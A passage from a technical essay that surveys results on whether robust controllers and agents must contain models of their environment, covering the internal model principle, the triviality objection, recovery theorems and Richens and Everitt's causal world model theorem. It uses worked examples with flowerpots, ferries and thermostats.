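A controller with 20 state variables and an exosystem with two have 22 in total. Specifying a constant and eleven harmonics takes 23 numbers, so the controller fails for some mixture of them. Reducing ε to a millionth does not help, because the mixture can shrink with ε and still have 23 free numbers. The same counting rule applies to linear plants, but here the required inputs span infinitely many directions.

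The class is too wide because it leaves the form of q unrestricted. If q could only be a polynomial of degree three or less, it could add no harmonic above the third, and a controller with one integrator and three oscillators would remove the error however large the coefficients were. The difficulty also doesn't arise with constant signals, because any function of a constant is constant. So in the heated room, an integrator still brings the error to zero after a small nonlinear change in how the room loses heat, as long as the loop stays stable.

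Bin, Astolfi and Marconi list what known designs achieve for different classes. The main cases, all of which presuppose a stable loop, are these.

| Small changes allowed | Internal model | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients of a linear plant, with the exosystem fixed | Linear | Zero error |
| Coefficients of a polynomial plant of fixed degree, with a linear exosystem fixed | Linear | Zero error |
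| Values and slopes of a nonlinear plant's functions, with constant outside signals | Integrators | Zero error |
| Values and slopes of the functions in both plant and exosystem | Linear | No error at the chosen frequencies |
| Values and slopes of the functions in both plant and exosystem | Nonlinear | Error below a chosen bound |

In the fourth case the error may not vanish. If the loop settles into a motion with a known period, a controller with an integrator and ten oscillators at multiples of the basic frequency removes the constant term and the first ten harmonics from the error, but the eleventh may remain.

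The impossibility result does not cover controllers that switch abruptly between rules or controllers with infinitely many state variables. *Nonlinear Robust Periodic Output Regulation of Minimum Phase Systems* (2021) studies the second kind, using an internal model made of many oscillators, perhaps infinitely many. Earlier work had left it unclear whether an infinite number would achieve exact regulation, and whether the range of starting states from which the loop settles would shrink to nothing as the number grew. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi doubt that either kind of controller would matter much in practice, since building one may require approximations that make regulation inexact. They conclude that approximate regulation is the right aim for uncertain nonlinear systems.

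### Robust and adaptive regulation

Control theorists traditionally call regulation *robust* if it survives changes in the plant while the exosystem's equation stays the same, and *adaptive* if the exosystem's equation changes. This distinction makes sense for linear systems because only a change in the exosystem can alter the frequencies that the controller must generate.

Bin, Astolfi and Marconi argue that the distinction between changes in the plant and changes in the exosystem loses its meaning for nonlinear systems, and their counterexample supports this. Only the plant changes across their cases, yet the controller has to generate new frequencies. At zero error, it has to produce the same signal whether a second harmonic comes from a nonlinearity in the plant or from a second oscillator in the exosystem.

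More recent work has further blurred the division. Wang, Guay and Braatz (2026), in *Nonadaptive Learning in Robust Nonlinear Output Regulation*, handle unknown plant parameters and unknown exosystem frequencies with the same controller. They test it on a Duffing system, which behaves like a weight on a spring whose stiffness changes as it stretches. The output has to follow a sine wave whose frequency σ lies somewhere between 0.1 and 1. The spring's force contains the cube of the displacement, and the cube of a sine wave at frequency σ contains both σ and 3σ. The signal s that the controller must generate therefore satisfies

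s⁗ + 10σ²·s″ + 9σ⁴·s = 0.

The exosystem has one frequency and two state variables, but this equation has two frequencies and needs four state variables.

The controller contains a filter with eight state variables and fixed coefficients. Once the filter has settled, a fixed formula recovers both s and the unknown coefficients 10σ² and 9σ⁴ from its state. In a simulation with σ = 0.5, the estimates converged to the true values and the error came close to zero within 50 seconds. Wang and colleagues call the method nonadaptive because it has no separate rule for updating the estimated coefficients, although the simulated controller raises one feedback gain while an error remains.

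In a classical regulator the frequency is part of the controller's rule, but here the controller recovers it from its own state. The rule still contains an assumed limit on the number of frequencies. Wang and colleagues get that limit by assuming that the required input is a polynomial in the outside signals, which also means the counterexample doesn't apply to their result. What must be built into a regulator therefore depends on everything that stays fixed across the class, not just on whether an engineer assigns the variation to the plant or to the exosystem.

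### Five questions for a robustness condition

Trained systems have no standard division into plant and exosystem, so anyone proposing a counterpart to structural stability has to supply the equivalent details, which can be found by answering five questions.

1. Is the variation class defined? A system may tolerate large changes of one kind and fail under tiny changes of another, as the plants with the shared power supply did. The definition should also name the performance that has to survive.

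2. What stays fixed across the class? A classical regulator copies the exosystem's rule, which its class holds fixed, so the fixed part is the natural place to look for whatever every successful system has in common.

3. Is the system told which variation it faces? The integrator is not told the gain. A controller that received the reference and the current gain could divide one by the other, and would need neither feedback nor an integrator. It would, however, need to know how the right input depends on the gain, which the integrator does not. Telling the system about the variation therefore changes what it has to contain.

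4. Does every solution without a model fail somewhere in the class? Plain proportional feedback is exact for sealed water tanks, so a class made up only of sealed tanks would never expose a controller's lack of an integrator, however many tanks it included. Adding a single leaking tank would.

5. Can any system succeed across all of it? If none can, it is still true that every successful system contains a model, but only because there are no successful systems. The tank process with all valve positions is such a class, and so, for smooth controllers of finite size, is the set of all small continuous perturbations in the counterexample. One can then narrow the class or settle for approximate success, but a narrower class may need a smaller model, and a tolerance for error may let in systems that have none.

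## What counts as containing a model

The definition of "model" determines whether a robustness condition rules out every solution without one. Writers on regulators and agents use the word in at least four senses, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that even "world model" has no precise definition.

A courier robot that delivers parcels across a river could contain a model of a ferry in four senses. The ferry is one way across, and it shuttles back and forth in a fixed cycle but does not run every day. The robot might contain a counter that cycles in step with the ferry, with a different state for each position of the boat. This is a *match*, which is what the control theorem establishes between regulator and exosystem. Information about the ferry is *recoverable* from the robot's policy if an outsider could work out how often the ferry is cancelled from the routes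 the robot would take in various circumstances. The robot's memory *stores* whether yesterday's ferry sailed if the memory differs according to whether it did. Finally, the robot has a model *in use* if some part of it forecasts whether the ferry will sail and the forecast determines the route. This sense is closest to the everyday idea of a model, and each of the other three can exist without it.

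### The rock and the waves

In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani argues that a match is too easy to obtain to count as a model. He criticizes Wonham's abstract version of the principle, which concludes that while regulation is perfect, the controller's next state depends only on its present state, and each exosystem state corresponds to a different controller state.

His opening example is a bicycle with a suspension spring, riding over bumpy ground that gradually levels out. The ground is the exosystem, the frame is the plant and the spring is the controller. Each height of the ground gives the spring a different length, so the spring satisfies both conditions. But the spring changes length only because the ground pushes on it, and it could not be used to simulate the terrain if it were removed from the bicycle.

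One could reply that the exosystem must stop influencing the controller once regulation is perfect. Thobani then gives the example of a rock on a beach, where waves arrive at regular intervals, alternating between high and low.

1. The rock is radioactive, and its emissions change so reliably that it is in a different state at every moment. It therefore contains a clock, with readings 0, 1, 2 and so on.
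2. The wave at time 0 moves the rock. A high wave flings it up the beach, out of reach of later waves, and a low wave drags it down to the seabed, where it stays. No later wave affects it.
3. The rock's full state is its clock reading together with its location. The location shows how the sequence of waves began, and the reading shows how many waves have come since, so the two together fix the height of the present wave.
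4. Now sort the full states into two groups. Group A contains every state that occurs together with a high wave, and group B every state that occurs together with a low one.

| Clock reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock on the beach | A | B | A | B |
| Rock on the seabed | B | A | B | A |

5. High waves always go with A and low waves with B, so the match is one-to-one. A is always followed by B and B by A, so the rock's next group depends only on its present group. The rock meets both conditions, although it regulates nothing.

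The same sorting works for any deterministic exosystem, as long as the supposed controller contains a clock and a lasting record of the exosystem's initial state.

Thobani explains that the rock does not use the match for anything. A person could not easily use it either, because the groups are defined in terms of the waves. To read the rock without looking at the sea, a person would need a list of the states in each group, which would be infinite because the clock never repeats. This example has a shortcut, since even readings belong to A and odd ones to B. But anyone who knows that only even and odd matter already knows that the waves alternate, so the knowledge is in the rule for reading the rock. Thobani concludes that a genuine model must make predictions that an agent can use to guide its behaviour.

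I think a distinction is needed here between the abstract theorem and the regulators it describes.

 

The objection succeeds against the abstract theorem, which concludes only that states correspond. In the linear theory, the regulator's state also affects the plant. When the reference alternates between 10 and −10, the controller u(t+1) = −u(t) − 0.25·e(t) reverses its input at the moment the reference reverses, without an error to trigger the change. If someone changed its stored value from 5 to 6, the plant's output would immediately go from 10 to 12. Moving the rock to another group, by contrast, would change nothing else. In the linear case, the plant needs an input that only the controller can supply, and the controller uses the match to produce it.

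### What a match leaves out

We can learn little about agents from even a nontrivial match, partly because it is only a correlation. Two identical music boxes wound at the same moment in different houses pass through matching states, but stopping one has no effect on the other. An integrator does respond to changes in its reference, but only through an error, and the theorem covers only states with zero error.

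That restriction is serious for an agent, because an agent has to bring the world from bad states into good ones. A courier robot that has just missed the ferry has to choose its next action from the wrong side of the river, and a match that holds only while every delivery is on time would not help it do that.

The theorem also requires the controller to run undriven when the error is zero, which learned agents seldom do. An agent playing a video game receives every frame, even when it is playing perfectly. Baltieri and colleagues point out that even ordinary error feedback breaks this assumption if there is noise and the target includes a margin for error, because the controller must keep reacting to stay within the margin. Chance in the exosystem is also a problem, because if a coin toss decided whether the next reference was 10 or −10, no undriven deterministic controller could stay matched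 to it.

### Models as interpretations

Virgo and colleagues respond to the triviality objection by accepting that every good regulator has a model and asking how much the model contains. For them, a model consists of beliefs that an observer can consistently attribute to the agent.

For example, a crude thermostat might control a room that warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat receives the reading "cold" at 19 degrees, "hot" at 22 and "fine" in between. It switches the heater on after "cold" and off after "hot", and otherwise leaves it alone. If the room starts at 19 degrees with the heater on, the temperature rises to 22, falls back to 19 and repeats this cycle. The temperature is 19, 20 or 21 whenever the heater is on, and 20, 21 or 22 whenever it is off.

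An observer can therefore treat "on" as the belief that the temperature is 19, 20 or 21. After one step of heating, it must be 20, 21 or 22. If the reading is "hot", only 22 is still possible, and the thermostat switches to "off", whose belief includes 22. If the reading is "fine", 20 and 21 are still possible, and the thermostat stays "on", whose belief includes both. The new belief is less precise than the evidence allows, but it never excludes a temperature that is still possible. Virgo and colleagues permit this kind of forgetting.

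They prove that such an interpretation exists for every deterministic agent that can keep its system on target indefinitely from some starting point, even if the agent observes its environment only partially. The proof starts from a set of joint states of agent and environment that are all on target and that the system never leaves once inside. Each agent state is then interpreted as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in this set. These beliefs update consistently because the system never leaves the set.

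The beliefs are thus another description of successful regulation, and they depend on the observer's choice of target and of set. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief attributed to it never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Because Virgo and colleagues' theorem assumes no robustness, it covers the doorstop but cannot show which kinds of variation would force an agent to be more like the detective.

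Baltieri and colleagues give a similar reading of the control theorem itself. Each controller state stands for the set of environment states that can accompany it, and these sets change over time as a Bayesian reasoner's beliefs would, except that the possibilities have no probabilities attached. Observations ordinarily change a Bayesian reasoner's beliefs, but here they make no difference, as when someone keeps track of the date by counting days and never checks a calendar. The control theorist's model is therefore a narrow special case of the Bayesian one.

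Baltieri and colleagues also question Wonham's premise that, once regulation is perfect, each exosystem state corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. They find this assumption strong and hard to motivate. Without it, the controller still has a model in their sense, but the model is of the entire loop, including the plant and the controller itself.

### Recovering a model from a policy

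*General agents contain world models* argues for recoverability instead. It proves that if an agent is competent at enough multi-step goals, its policy determines, within a known error, how its environment responds to actions. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, extend the result to partially observed environments, provided that episodes restart.

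The objection about the rock does not apply to this sense of "model". Sorting the rock's states required knowledge of the waves, but the recovery procedure uses only the policy, and the same procedure works for every agent and environment that meets the theorem's assumptions.

The procedure relies on the agent's competence. Suppose the courier robot can also send parcels by van, and a notice each morning gives the chance that the van will get through, as a multiple of ten from 10 to 90 per cent. The robot's policy is a table with nine entries. The robot takes the ferry when the van's chance is 60 per cent or less, and the van when it is 70 per cent or more. Anyone who knows that the robot always picks the more reliable option can conclude that the ferry runs on between 60 and 70 per cent of days. If the robot's builder had filled in the table by tossing coins, nobody could infer anything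 about the ferry from it.

*General agents contain world models* draws the same contrast with older theorems in decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's, which assign beliefs and preferences to any agent whose choices are sufficiently consistent. Those beliefs explain the agent's choices but need not be true of the environment. If we assume only that the agent does well according to its own model, the recovery procedure returns that model, whether or not it is accurate.

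The paper acknowledges that its theorem does not show that the agent uses the recovered model, for example to plan. The first robot's table contains only the names of vehicles, not forecasts. A second robot could instead store the single number 0.65, its estimate of the ferry's reliability, and compare it with the notice every morning. The two robots always make the same choices, so anything recoverable from one robot's policy is also recoverable from the other's. Examining only the policy therefore cannot reveal which robot makes a forecast.

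The paper also infers that a capable agent's *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input, must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of them. This is true of the activations that all possible queries would produce, taken together, but not necessarily of those present at any one moment. For example, when the notice gives the van a 30 per cent chance, the robot with the table looks up one entry, "ferry", which would be the same if the ferry ran on 95 per cent of days.

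If the ferry's reliability falls to 35 per cent, replacing the stored 0.65 with 0.35 corrects one robot's choices at 40, 50 and 60 per cent. Someone would have to rewrite three separate entries in the other robot's table.

Real agents plausibly face far too many goals for a lookup table, so a network of limited size has to exploit some regularity in the environment. This argument about storage is not part of the recovery theorem, and it does not show that the regularity takes the form of a forecast. Recovery can also miss a model that exists. *General agents contain world models* acknowledges that an agent may know its environment well but plan so badly that its policy does not reveal this knowledge, though examining its activations might.

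### Evidence that a model is in use

Showing that a system uses a model requires looking inside it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* requires that some simple function, such as a weighted sum, can compute the state of the world from the network's activations. By its standard, even perfect prediction is not enough, since a program could predict the next board in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences.

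It then adds conditions to exclude trivial cases. The same kind of function must not work equally well on the raw input. A robot that saves all its camera footage stores a great deal about the ferry but has learned nothing by doing so. Floris Takens proved that even a series of single measurements, if long enough, can contain a full copy of the system that produced them. The rest of the network must also depend on the information, because one half of a layer could hold a perfect description of the world while all later layers read only the other half.

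The paper's main example is a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Its developers found a single neuron whose activity tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. By fixing the neuron's value, they could make the network write positive or negative text. The neuron therefore affects what the network writes, but does not alone determine the next character. A network may also combine a model with cruder methods. Researchers found that a network trained on the game Othello represented the board but also relied on brittle rules of thumb.

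*General agents contain world models* warns that tests which alter a representation and check whether behaviour adapts correctly risk being circular, because a causal world model would produce just that behaviour. The warning applies if researchers assume that the behaviour will adapt. In the experiment with the reviews, they observed that it did, and it might not have.

Some tests for whether a system contains a model are so loose that almost any system passes. Philosophers met this problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation, because almost anything qualifies if physical states can be matched to computational ones freely enough. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, also require the match to hold under interventions. Changing the physical system and then translating the result into computational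 terms must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the computation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that this is still too weak if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task then matches any algorithm for it. They also tested language models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm tracks the order of the names. With a flexible enough translation, models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly under intervention, although they could not do the task. They no longer matched it when the test sentences used different names from those used to fit the translation. An intervention is therefore good evidence of use only if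 the translation is simple or continues to work on new cases.

Which claim is justified depends on the kind of evidence. The internal model principle shows that part of the controller matches the dynamics of the external signals, and in the linear theory that part also drives the plant. Recovery theorems justify saying that a policy *determines* facts about the environment, and theorems about memory justify saying that an agent *stores* information that distinguishes one situation from another. Saying that an agent *uses* a model requires evidence that its actions depend on the component that makes the predictions.

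## Distribution shift that the agent is told about

The robustness condition in Richens and Everitt's *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024) is that the agent's regret stays low across a large enough set of changes in its surroundings. They prove that an agent meeting this condition must have learned a causal model of its environment, and they present this as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. Their agent receives an exact description of each change before it acts.

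### Causal models and interventions

Suppose an agent bets on whether a flowerpot contains a sprout. Two thirds of the pots have wet soil. Sprouts have come up in 90 per cent of the wet pots and 60 per cent of the dry ones, or 80 per cent of all pots. Let X = 1 mean that the soil is wet and Y = 1 mean that the pot contains a sprout.

Water may make the seeds sprout, or the gardener may tend to water pots where something has already come up. Both explanations fit the percentages equally well, but they imply different results if someone soaked every pot before the bet. Under the first, 90 per cent of the pots would contain a sprout, while under the second the figure would still be 80 per cent.

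A *causal Bayesian network* shows which explanation is right. It is a diagram without loops, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. Multiplying the relevant entries gives the probability of any overall state of affairs. To predict the effect of forcing a variable to a value, one replaces only that variable's table. Soaking the pots therefore changes the chance of a sprout only if an arrow leads from X to Y. Richens and Everitt add the agent's decision to the diagram, along with the utility, the score the agent tries to maximise. The decision's table is the agent's policy.

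The allowed changes are built from *local interventions*. A local intervention replaces each value v of a variable with f(v), without regard to any other variable. It might force the variable to one value, swap yes and no, or move an object by a fixed distance. An instruction such as "make Y depend on X" does not qualify. It would create a loop if X already depended on Y, so one would need to know the diagram in advance to tell whether the instruction made sense. A *mixture* picks one of several local interventions at random, with set probabilities. The variation class consists of all mixtures of local interventions on the environment's variables, including changes that hide some of the agent's observations.

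### The assumptions and the three theorems

The first assumption is that the task is *unmediated*, meaning the agent's decision does not influence the environment variables that the utility depends on. Betting on a sprout does not make it grow, and labelling a photograph does not change what it shows. Heating a room, by contrast, is a mediated task.

The second assumption, *domain dependence*, is that no single policy is best for every distribution of the environment's variables. Without it, an agent could be robust without any knowledge of its environment, like the regulator that kept its room at 20 degrees by always closing the shutter. Richens and Everitt also assume that the list of variables and the utility function are known.

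By Theorem 1, for almost all environments that meet the two assumptions, an optimal agent's policies across the whole class determine the causal diagram, and every probability in it, for all variables that influence the utility. These include variables that influence it only through what the agent observes. The exceptions require an exact coincidence among the probabilities and utilities. One exception is an environment in which a variable changes the spread of the utility but not its average, so it never affects which decision is best.

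Theorem 2 covers agents with regret of up to δ. Their policies determine an approximate model, and for small δ the error in each probability is at most proportional to δ. The recovered diagram contains no false arrows, but it may omit arrows for weak effects.

Conversely, by Theorem 3, anyone who has the causal model can compute an optimal policy for every shift in the class, and an approximate model is enough for low regret. The same model works for any other utility that depends on the same variables. So for an agent that receives a description of each shift, being robust across the class takes the same information as having a causal model.

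### How a changed bet reveals a probability

Suppose a correct bet earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. An agent's bets on untouched pots then reveal little about what it knows. It bets on a sprout because the chance of one, 80 per cent, is more than half, and it would make the same bet at 55 or 99 per cent.

Now suppose that someone will pull out any sprout with probability q, and the agent knows q. This is a mixture that forces Y to 0 with probability q and otherwise leaves the pot alone. The chance of a sprout is now (1 − q)·P(Y=1), where P(Y=1) is the original chance. As q rises, the best bet flips when this chance reaches one half. If the flip comes at q*, then

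P(Y=1) = 0.5 / (1 − q*).

An optimal agent in this environment switches bets at q* = 0.375, so an observer can calculate that the original chance was 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls this the switch-point trick and describes the whole proof as a repetition of it. Richens and Everitt's algorithm locates the switch by trying many random values of q and counting how often the agent makes each bet.

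If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.1, the flip is less informative. The regret from the worse bet is the difference between the chance of a sprout and the chance of no sprout, which is at most 0.1 when q is between 0.3125 and 0.4375. The agent may bet either way in that interval, so the flip may come anywhere within it, and the estimate may be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89. Halving the permitted regret to 0.05 narrows the estimate's range to 0.76–0.84.

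### How the bets reveal what causes what

To find out whether wet soil causes sprouting, the observer repeats the procedure once with every pot soaked and once with every pot kept dry.

| True explanation | Flip with soaked pots | Flip with dry pots |
|---|---|---|
| Water makes seeds sprout | q = 0.44 | q = 0.17 |
| The gardener waters pots with sprouts | q = 0.375 | q = 0.375 |

If the two flips differ, X influences Y. The table also shows why the agent needs to know more than the percentages. Suppose the pots are kept dry and q is 0.3. If water makes seeds sprout, the chance of a sprout is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the agent should bet against it. If the gardener's habits explain the pattern, the chance is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the agent should bet on it. Both environments produce the same observations when nobody intervenes, so an agent that always bets correctly must somehow distinguish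 them.

Even with a regret of up to 0.1, the bets would show for certain that soaking matters, because the possible ranges for 90 and 60 per cent are far enough apart. They might not reveal a smaller effect, such as a rise in the chance of a sprout from 78 to 82 per cent.

The full proof starts from the utility and finds its direct causes, then their causes, and so on. Suppose rain wets the soil, and the flip comes at q = 1/3 when a cover keeps the rain off. The chance of a sprout in a covered pot is then 0.75. The observer already knows that this chance is 0.9 in wet soil and 0.6 in dry soil, so half of the covered pots must have wet soil.

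This last step divides by 0.3, the difference that wet soil makes to the chance of a sprout, so an error of 0.03 in the chance of a sprout becomes an error of 0.1 in the chance of wet soil. Theorem 2 guarantees only that the errors are proportional to the regret when the regret is small, and the factor can be large for causes that act through several weak links.

### A test on simulated agents

Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 environments. Each had a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. They drew the direction of causation, the probabilities and the utility at random. A program acted as the agent. It calculated the better decision after each intervention, but chose at random whenever both decisions met the regret limit. The algorithm received only these decisions.

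Richens and Everitt expressed the regret limit as a share of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift. With a limit of 30 per cent, the algorithm found the correct causal structure in about 90 per cent of the environments, compared with half for guessing the direction of the arrow. The errors in the recovered probabilities also grew with the regret limit, but apparently less than proportionally. In a few cases sampling error led to impossible probabilities, and they replaced the result with a random guess.

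The experiment shows that the extraction does not require a perfect agent, at least with two variables. It provides no evidence that trained networks satisfy the theorem's premise, because the program met the regret limit by construction.

### Comparison with structural stability

Richens and Everitt define their variation class exactly, but it is far larger than the neighbourhood of small changes that structural stability requires. Their agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, however drastic. Setting all the variables to randomly chosen values can produce any distribution. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”*, a commentary on the paper, objects that the broader the class is, the less realistic the agent becomes.

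Small shifts would not be enough here. If q never exceeded 0.1, always betting on a sprout would be optimal for any original chance above about 56 per cent. The agent would only need to know that the chance was above that threshold, and its bets would show nothing more precise. In the control theorem, tiny changes are enough because the error must be exactly zero. Small changes affect a choice between two bets only if the bets are almost equally good, so the shifts must be large enough to flip the agent's choice for each probability that the proof recovers.

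The regret limit must also hold for every shift in the class, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that exceeds the limit on even one shift. *What Capable Agents Must Know* describes this worst-case requirement as much stronger than its own limit on average regret.

The utility, the list of variables, and the tables of the variables that a given intervention leaves alone stay fixed. The recovered model consists of these tables. The result resembles the control theorem, in which the controller's rule also matches what stays fixed across the class, but this result covers more of the environment. A regulator copies the exosystem and need not contain a description of the plant, whereas the agent's policies determine everything that influences the utility.

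This depends on the agent being told about the change but not its result. For example, if the agent learns that someone will remove sprouts with probability 0.3, it must already know that the chance of a sprout was 80 per cent to conclude that it is now 56 per cent. If the agent were told the 56 per cent directly, it could bet correctly every time without knowing anything about flowerpots.

The theorem shows only that the model can be recovered from the policy, and *Math for AI safety* notes that the extraction assumes unlimited exact queries. The *Illustrated Summary* adds that the recovered model depends on the observer's choice of variables. An observer who asks a medical system about sodium intake and arterial stiffness would get a different causal diagram than one who asks the same system about dietary habits and life expectancy. The *Illustrated Summary* therefore treats each diagram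 as the system's implied beliefs about those variables, not as a component that the system uses.

### Agents that receive no description

Real agents learn about changes through sensors that are part of the world. The *Illustrated Summary* objects that the agent in the theorem has, in effect, an extra sense organ outside the world. One author of the theorem's paper agreed that conditioning on the intervention is unnatural, but pointed to an argument that the result carries over.

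Suppose an agent keeps its regret low across the class without receiving any description. If it were given the descriptions, it could ignore them and do just as well, so Theorem 2, which applies to low-regret agents that receive descriptions, would apply to it. Any knowledge that robustness requires when the agent receives a description is therefore also necessary when it does not.

The argument is valid, but it does not show that such an agent can exist. An agent that sees nothing before it bets must follow the same policy whether the pots are untouched or someone has removed every sprout. Even if it randomizes its bets optimally, its regret will be at least 0.375 in one of these two cases. The proof includes cases in which the agent's observations are hidden, so an agent with no other evidence about the shift cannot keep its regret low across the full class. The theorem holds for agents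 without such evidence only because none of them can meet its low-regret condition.

An agent might instead gather evidence after the change. The formal definition allows this, since it specifies the agent's final policy in each domain but not how the agent reached it. Suppose that in every new domain an agent tries both bets on a thousand pots and then keeps the one that earned more. Its final bets would switch at close to the right points, and an observer could recover a good approximation of the causal model from them. But the agent did not have this model when it entered the domain. It learned which bet to keep from the pots, much as the integrator reached the right input from the error without any record of the gain.

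Richens and Everitt therefore base their claim about agents on the case without retraining, where the agent has only its prior knowledge and the description of the shift. For learning systems in general, they conclude that the training data from all the domains together must be enough to determine the causal model. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* examines what the agent's memory must distinguish when the agent gets no description of the shift.

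### Decisions that affect the environment

The assumption that the agent's decision does not affect the environment excludes every regulator, since a regulator works by changing the plant. Richens and Everitt expected that this assumption could be dropped. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that robust agents must have learned a causal model even when their actions affect the environment.

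Their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), describes an algorithm for this. In its main example, the decision D influences a variable B, and the agent earns 1 if D matches another variable, A. The algorithm has to determine whether B influences A. With B forced to 0, an optimal agent chooses D = 0. If someone also forces A to 1 with probability 2/7, both choices become equally good. The original chance that A = 0 must therefore have been 0.5/(5/7) = 0.7. The same procedure with B forced to 1 gives 0.1, so B does influence A. The calculation is the same as in the flowerpot example, but here the agent's decision can affect the environment.

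The workshop algorithm needs substantial prior knowledge, however. The observer must already know which variables the decision directly influences, what else influences them, and all the probabilities in their tables. In the example, the observer knows from the start how D affects B, and the algorithm finds only what lies beyond that first effect. If a heater warmed the room within a single time step, the observer would need to know in advance how the heater affects the room, which is part of the plant.

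This restriction matters less when the agent acts repeatedly. For that case, Ceriscioli and Mohan examine two successive time steps and treat the earlier action as another environment variable. The observer still has to know what an action affects within the same time step, but the algorithm can recover the action's effects on the next step. If the heater's power affected only the next temperature reading, the algorithm could learn from the agent's choices how the room responds to heating.

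The algorithm also requires a perfectly optimal agent, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Twenty yes-or-no variables have more than a million combinations of values. The workshop paper announced work on agents with limited regret, but *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) still describes the conditions for extracting causal knowledge as needing deeper understanding.

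Even a perfect agent's choices can mislead an observer who sees them in too few circumstances. In another of Ceriscioli and Mohan's examples, an agent controls a farm's irrigation. Rain saturates the soil during the wet season, so an observer who saw only two consecutive days from that season might conclude that irrigation has no effect on soil moisture.

### Smaller sets of shifts

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls an agent robustly capable if its policy is optimal under every distributional shift. In practice, agents encounter only some of the possible shifts. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts still needs some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. They leave open which smaller sets of shifts would be enough to determine the full model.

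Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that an agent's competence in a single domain determines little about what it will do after a shift. They assume that a world model guides the agent and correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training domain.

In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the outcome. Treatment 1 leads to a good outcome in 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 in 40 per cent. The system then has to treat patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that agree exactly on blood pressure and outcomes under both treatments in the original population. The models predict these success rates for the new patients.

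| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 80% |
| Second model | 80% | 40% |

A system with either model would perform perfectly before the shift, but afterwards one model would lead it to choose treatment 1 and the other treatment 0. No one could tell from its earlier choices or their results which model it had.

An observer can sometimes rule out at least one decision in advance. Bellot and colleagues derive a condition for this, which tends to hold when the value that the intervention imposes was already common in the training domain. If most of the original patients had already had the blood pressure that the drug produces, their outcomes would be better evidence about the new patients. Knowing that the agent also predicts correctly in an additional domain, where someone has intervened, narrows the possibilities further. These results limit what an observer can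 infer about an agent's model, assuming it has one, so they do not establish which shifts would force an agent to have one.

For some limited sets of shifts, an agent needs much less than the full model. In an example from *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026), a few stable causes determine the quantity to be predicted, and many other measurements are related to those causes in ways that vary between domains. If the shift changes only these other relationships, a predictor that uses the stable causes works as well as before, even if the data as a whole look very different, and it needs no model of how the other measurements arise. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) likewise finds that knowing part of the causal diagram and which variables have shifted can be enough to identify relationships that remain useful.

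Most benchmarks for distribution shift require even less, because a feature with no causal connection to the answer may remain predictive in all the domains they test. In ColoredMNIST, for example, a classifier has to sort handwritten digits into two groups. A classifier that used only the digits' colour would be right about 90% of the time in the domain labelled +90% and 80% in the one labelled +80%, but only about 10% in the one labelled −90%, where the colour usually goes with the wrong group. If the benchmark contained only the first two domains, this classifier would appear robust even though it ignored the digits' shapes.

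*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports this pattern for standard training methods, which kept high accuracy in the first two domains and did poorly in the third. Adding a +70% domain left the worst result far below the typical one, while adding a −80% domain brought the two much closer because the methods could now learn from another domain in which the colour was misleading. According to *Spawrious* (2023), many common benchmarks contain no such reversal. In one, for example, the test images are several years newer than the training images.

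Including a reversal rules out the classifier that relies on colour, but a classifier can still succeed without a causal model of the environment. One that reads only the digit's shape can cope with any change in the colours without information about why particular digits have particular colours.

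## Changes in the environment that the agent must detect for itself

A classical regulator is not given the plant's gain. The closest counterpart for a trained agent is an environment whose dynamics differ between episodes, without a label showing how. Roboticists create such environments on purpose because a simulator never matches a real robot exactly. They train the policy in a simulator that draws new masses, friction and delays for every episode, hoping that the real robot will behave like one more draw. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) varied 95 such quantities while training a robot arm to push a puck to a target.

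Some hidden changes need no special response. The integrator u(t+1) = u(t) + 0.25·e(t) removes the error at any gain between 0 and 8, because a positive error always calls for more input. But if a wiring fault makes the gain −2, more input lowers the output, and the same rule multiplies the error by 1.5 at every step. A controller for gains of both 2 and −2 must respond to the same error in opposite ways, so it has to learn from experience which plant it is controlling.

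### Different actions at the same state

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* proves a theorem about such cases. An agent acts in one of several domains, and the domain stays the same throughout an episode. It sees the current state and its goal but no label for the domain. Its memory can be any function of its history, and it chooses actions based only on its memory and the goal.

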